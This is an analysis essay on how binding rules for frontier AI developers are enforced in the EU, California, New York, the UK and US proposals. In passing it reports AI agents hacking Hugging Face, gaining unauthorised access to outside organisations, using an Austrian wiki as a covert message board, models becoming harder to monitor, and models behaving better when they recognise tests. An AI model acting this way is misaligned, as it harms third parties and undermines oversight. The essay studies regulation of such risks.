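Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the same legal duties.

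Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. The chapter also gives the developer two days to file a first report after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. No Chinese developer is on the list.

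Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. By signing the European code, it accepted a similar task, this time overseen by a regulator. But the code doesn't require companies to publish the full framework, so outsiders may see little of it.

### From a conversation to a fine

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. But developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. According to the European Commission, the amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not delay the enforcement powers over these developers.

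A case would typically go through these steps:

1. The AI Office holds "technical compliance dialogues" with the developer, its preferred way of settling questions.
2. If these don't settle the matter, the Commission formally requests documents or information.
3. It tests the model or appoints independent experts to test it.
4. It requests changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can require a developer to reduce a risk if the tests raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
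5. It imposes a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover if turnover exceeds €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested change, even if the model isn't dangerous. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. It must also take account of any commitments the developer made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

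The Commission has been drafting the detailed procedure. Evaluators could require access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS. The Commission could also order urgent interim measures when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

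### Has the Commission used its powers?

The Commission has used its power to demand information, but by early December it had not fined anyone or opened a formal investigation. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, found them less simple than that suggested. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

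More than 30 companies received requests in the first round. Most of them were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to a report cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), so the round was largely a way to reach them. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The company filed an incident report with the Commission, whose spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it arrived. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki weeks before the public confirmation, so the report may well have been late. On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that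 in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

The AI Office then judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

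On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use, and that word would have little effect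 if everything before launch were exempt. The defence is also weaker for any model that was already on sale when the incident happened.

A court may have to decide whether the exemption covers internal testing. If it does, Europe's powers begin only when a product reaches the market, and an agent can do damage well before then.

Another weakness is that the Commission mostly relies on what developers tell it. In an open letter supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, three civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. The request is sensible because a fine for a false answer deters a company only if someone might discover the falsehood.

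### Making a company obey its own framework

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state does not test or approve models, but its attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to comply with its own framework. Previously, a company that broke such a promise faced only some criticism.

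Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines these incidents narrowly. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a hack that hurts nobody may not count even if the model is above the compute threshold. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, a stage outsiders rarely see. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

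New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, but gives companies much less time to report an incident. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to report a serious incident** | No "undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
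| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Can officials demand to test a model?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Can they order it off the market?** | Yes | No | No |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The American penalties are too small to deter such a company by themselves, though a public lawsuit could harm it in other ways, particularly if it is trying to sell shares or win government contracts.

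No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to start a case in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated the model's cyber risk "high". The group claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

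This dispute would have concerned only a company's reputation before SB 53, but it now also concerns a legal duty. Because the duty depends on text the company wrote, a developer's lawyers have a strong reason to make the next version vaguer. The law requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but it does not forbid weaker wording.

### Washington against the states

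Some federal politicians want to stop states from making such rules, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

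An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Congress now looks less likely to override it without putting federal safety duties in its place, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly due to concerns about AI and data centres.

Companies are right that a developer shouldn't have to write 50 versions of the same incident report. But the state laws passed so far are fairly similar, so this is a small administrative problem, and a single federal law could solve it by adopting the duties they impose and replacing them. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove the only binding American rules on frontier safety frameworks.

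### Britain's missing bill

The British government has promised to go beyond voluntary testing. Responding to an earlier parliamentary report, it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

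No such law has followed. In April 2026, a minister was asked about compulsory independent safety assessments. His written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said the government believed the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic tool, which a health regulator can examine, but it does little about an agent that escapes from its developer's test environment.

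A private member's bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond would have created an AI authority, written general principles into law and made businesses appoint AI officers. It passed the Lords but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. He reintroduced it in 2025, and it lapsed again. In June 2026 a member of the Lords was still asking the government to put AI principles into law, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

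A House of Commons committee made a stronger proposal in November 2026. In its report *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), the committee called for statutory access to models and for a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to stop a model.

The committee's plan sensibly separates AISI from the regulator, so AISI could stay a body of scientists while other officials took the decisions that companies would contest. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make AISI itself the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wants AISI to be an independent technical body and opposes giving it regulatory powers. If AISI passed every finding to the regulator, developers would soon stop seeing the two as separate, so a law would need to specify which findings it must pass on. The law should include any serious danger that the developer has failed to fix, but it probably needn't include a weakness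 repaired within days.

### American plans, from a statute for CAISI to a ban

The mildest American proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put CAISI's role into statute but leave its testing voluntary.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a tougher bill in September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A single violation lasting 30 days could cost $7.5 million, well above California's maximum. A daily penalty also gives a company a reason to fix the problem quickly.

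Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Parts of this plan go beyond the European law. The Commission can withdraw a finished model, but Amodei would let officials intervene while a developer is still training one. The waiting period would cover use inside the company, where it is disputed whether the AI Act applies. On-site evaluators would also be better placed to notice a problem than officials who send a questionnaire months later.

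Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would let developers continue if they passed its tests, while the ban would apply regardless of test results.

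The two sides disagree mainly about whether tests can be trusted. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, as some of the evidence on recent models suggests, a licence based on test results may be falsely reassuring, which favours the ban. But officials enforcing a ban would also need a way to recognise a "precursor", and critics read that term broadly, as the title of Reason's article shows. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would be easier to define, but AI already does much of the coding at leading laboratories, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much AI help to allow.

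### The case against compulsion

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He means that large companies can use regulation to protect themselves from smaller rivals, as he had similarly argued about Anthropic's draft bill. A revenue test like California's would again answer most of this objection. Lawmakers should worry at least as much about leading companies writing the safety tests, since that would leave the public with weak rules even if every start-up were exempt.

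Legal powers could also make companies less willing to cooperate with testers. A right to access would give testers a copy of the model, but it might not give them the unreleased safeguards, candid documents and daily contact that made AISI's and CAISI's tests productive. The European law partly deals with this by starting with informal dialogue and reserving fines for later. Nobody can know yet whether companies will stay candid after the first large fine.

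Meta's complaint about innovation is harder to assess, because there is no good estimate of what the code costs developers. Smaller European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it, so they probably didn't expect it to ruin them. A company that already runs its own safety tests can also give the regulator many of the same results.

Companies can also withhold products. In 2024 Meta kept image-reading versions of its Llama models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, although its main difficulty then was data protection law, not the AI Act. Large developers are unlikely to abandon a market as rich as Europe, but they may release some models there late or not at all.

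A developer that leaves a market can still endanger people who live there. OpenAI didn't need customers in Graz for its agents to use the wiki there. A British or European law can set conditions for developers that sell there, but it has much less power over one that doesn't. This is a reason for American rules in particular, because the leading closed models come from American companies.

### Did practice change when the duties became binding?

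California's SB 53 mostly binds companies that had already written safety frameworks. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and said that the law formalised many practices that leading developers already followed. The six Seoul signatories that had published nothing by then were mainly smaller or foreign companies, which the law's revenue and compute thresholds would probably exclude. The law therefore created few frameworks, and its main effect should be to stop companies from quietly abandoning the ones they have.

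Even that protection is incomplete, because a company can put the minimum in the document that a court can enforce and its bolder promises in a voluntary one. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document alongside the compliance framework, and in February 2026 it dropped the policy's unilateral commitment to pause. There is no evidence that SB 53 caused the change.

In Europe, the legal duty alone doesn't seem to have made developers more open. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the average score in Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The size of the fall means little, because the index changed its questions and covered different companies. Still, the scores show no jump in public disclosure during the year when the duties existed but the Commission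 could not yet enforce them.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and later reported the incident in Graz. Yet the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post, in which case the law did not give the EU early warning.

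The AI Office made more progress with formal requests than it had with voluntary disclosure. It found the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate, but by December both companies had answered its requests. A company that gives an incomplete answer to such a request now risks a fine. The public can't yet judge the answers because neither the companies nor the Commission has published them.

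The EU's access to models also improved around the time the Commission gained its powers. According to Sharecast News (2026), OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a cyber model in May 2026, but talks with Anthropic about Mythos were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The law may not be the reason for this, although the Commission could not have fined Anthropic for a refusal in May and could from August. OpenAI had offered access before the powers began, and Anthropic was gradually giving Mythos models to more organisations that defend computer systems, subject to the US government's approval. ENISA may have received the model as one of those organisations. A clearer test of the law's effect will come when the Commission asks to evaluate a model that its developer does not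 want to share.
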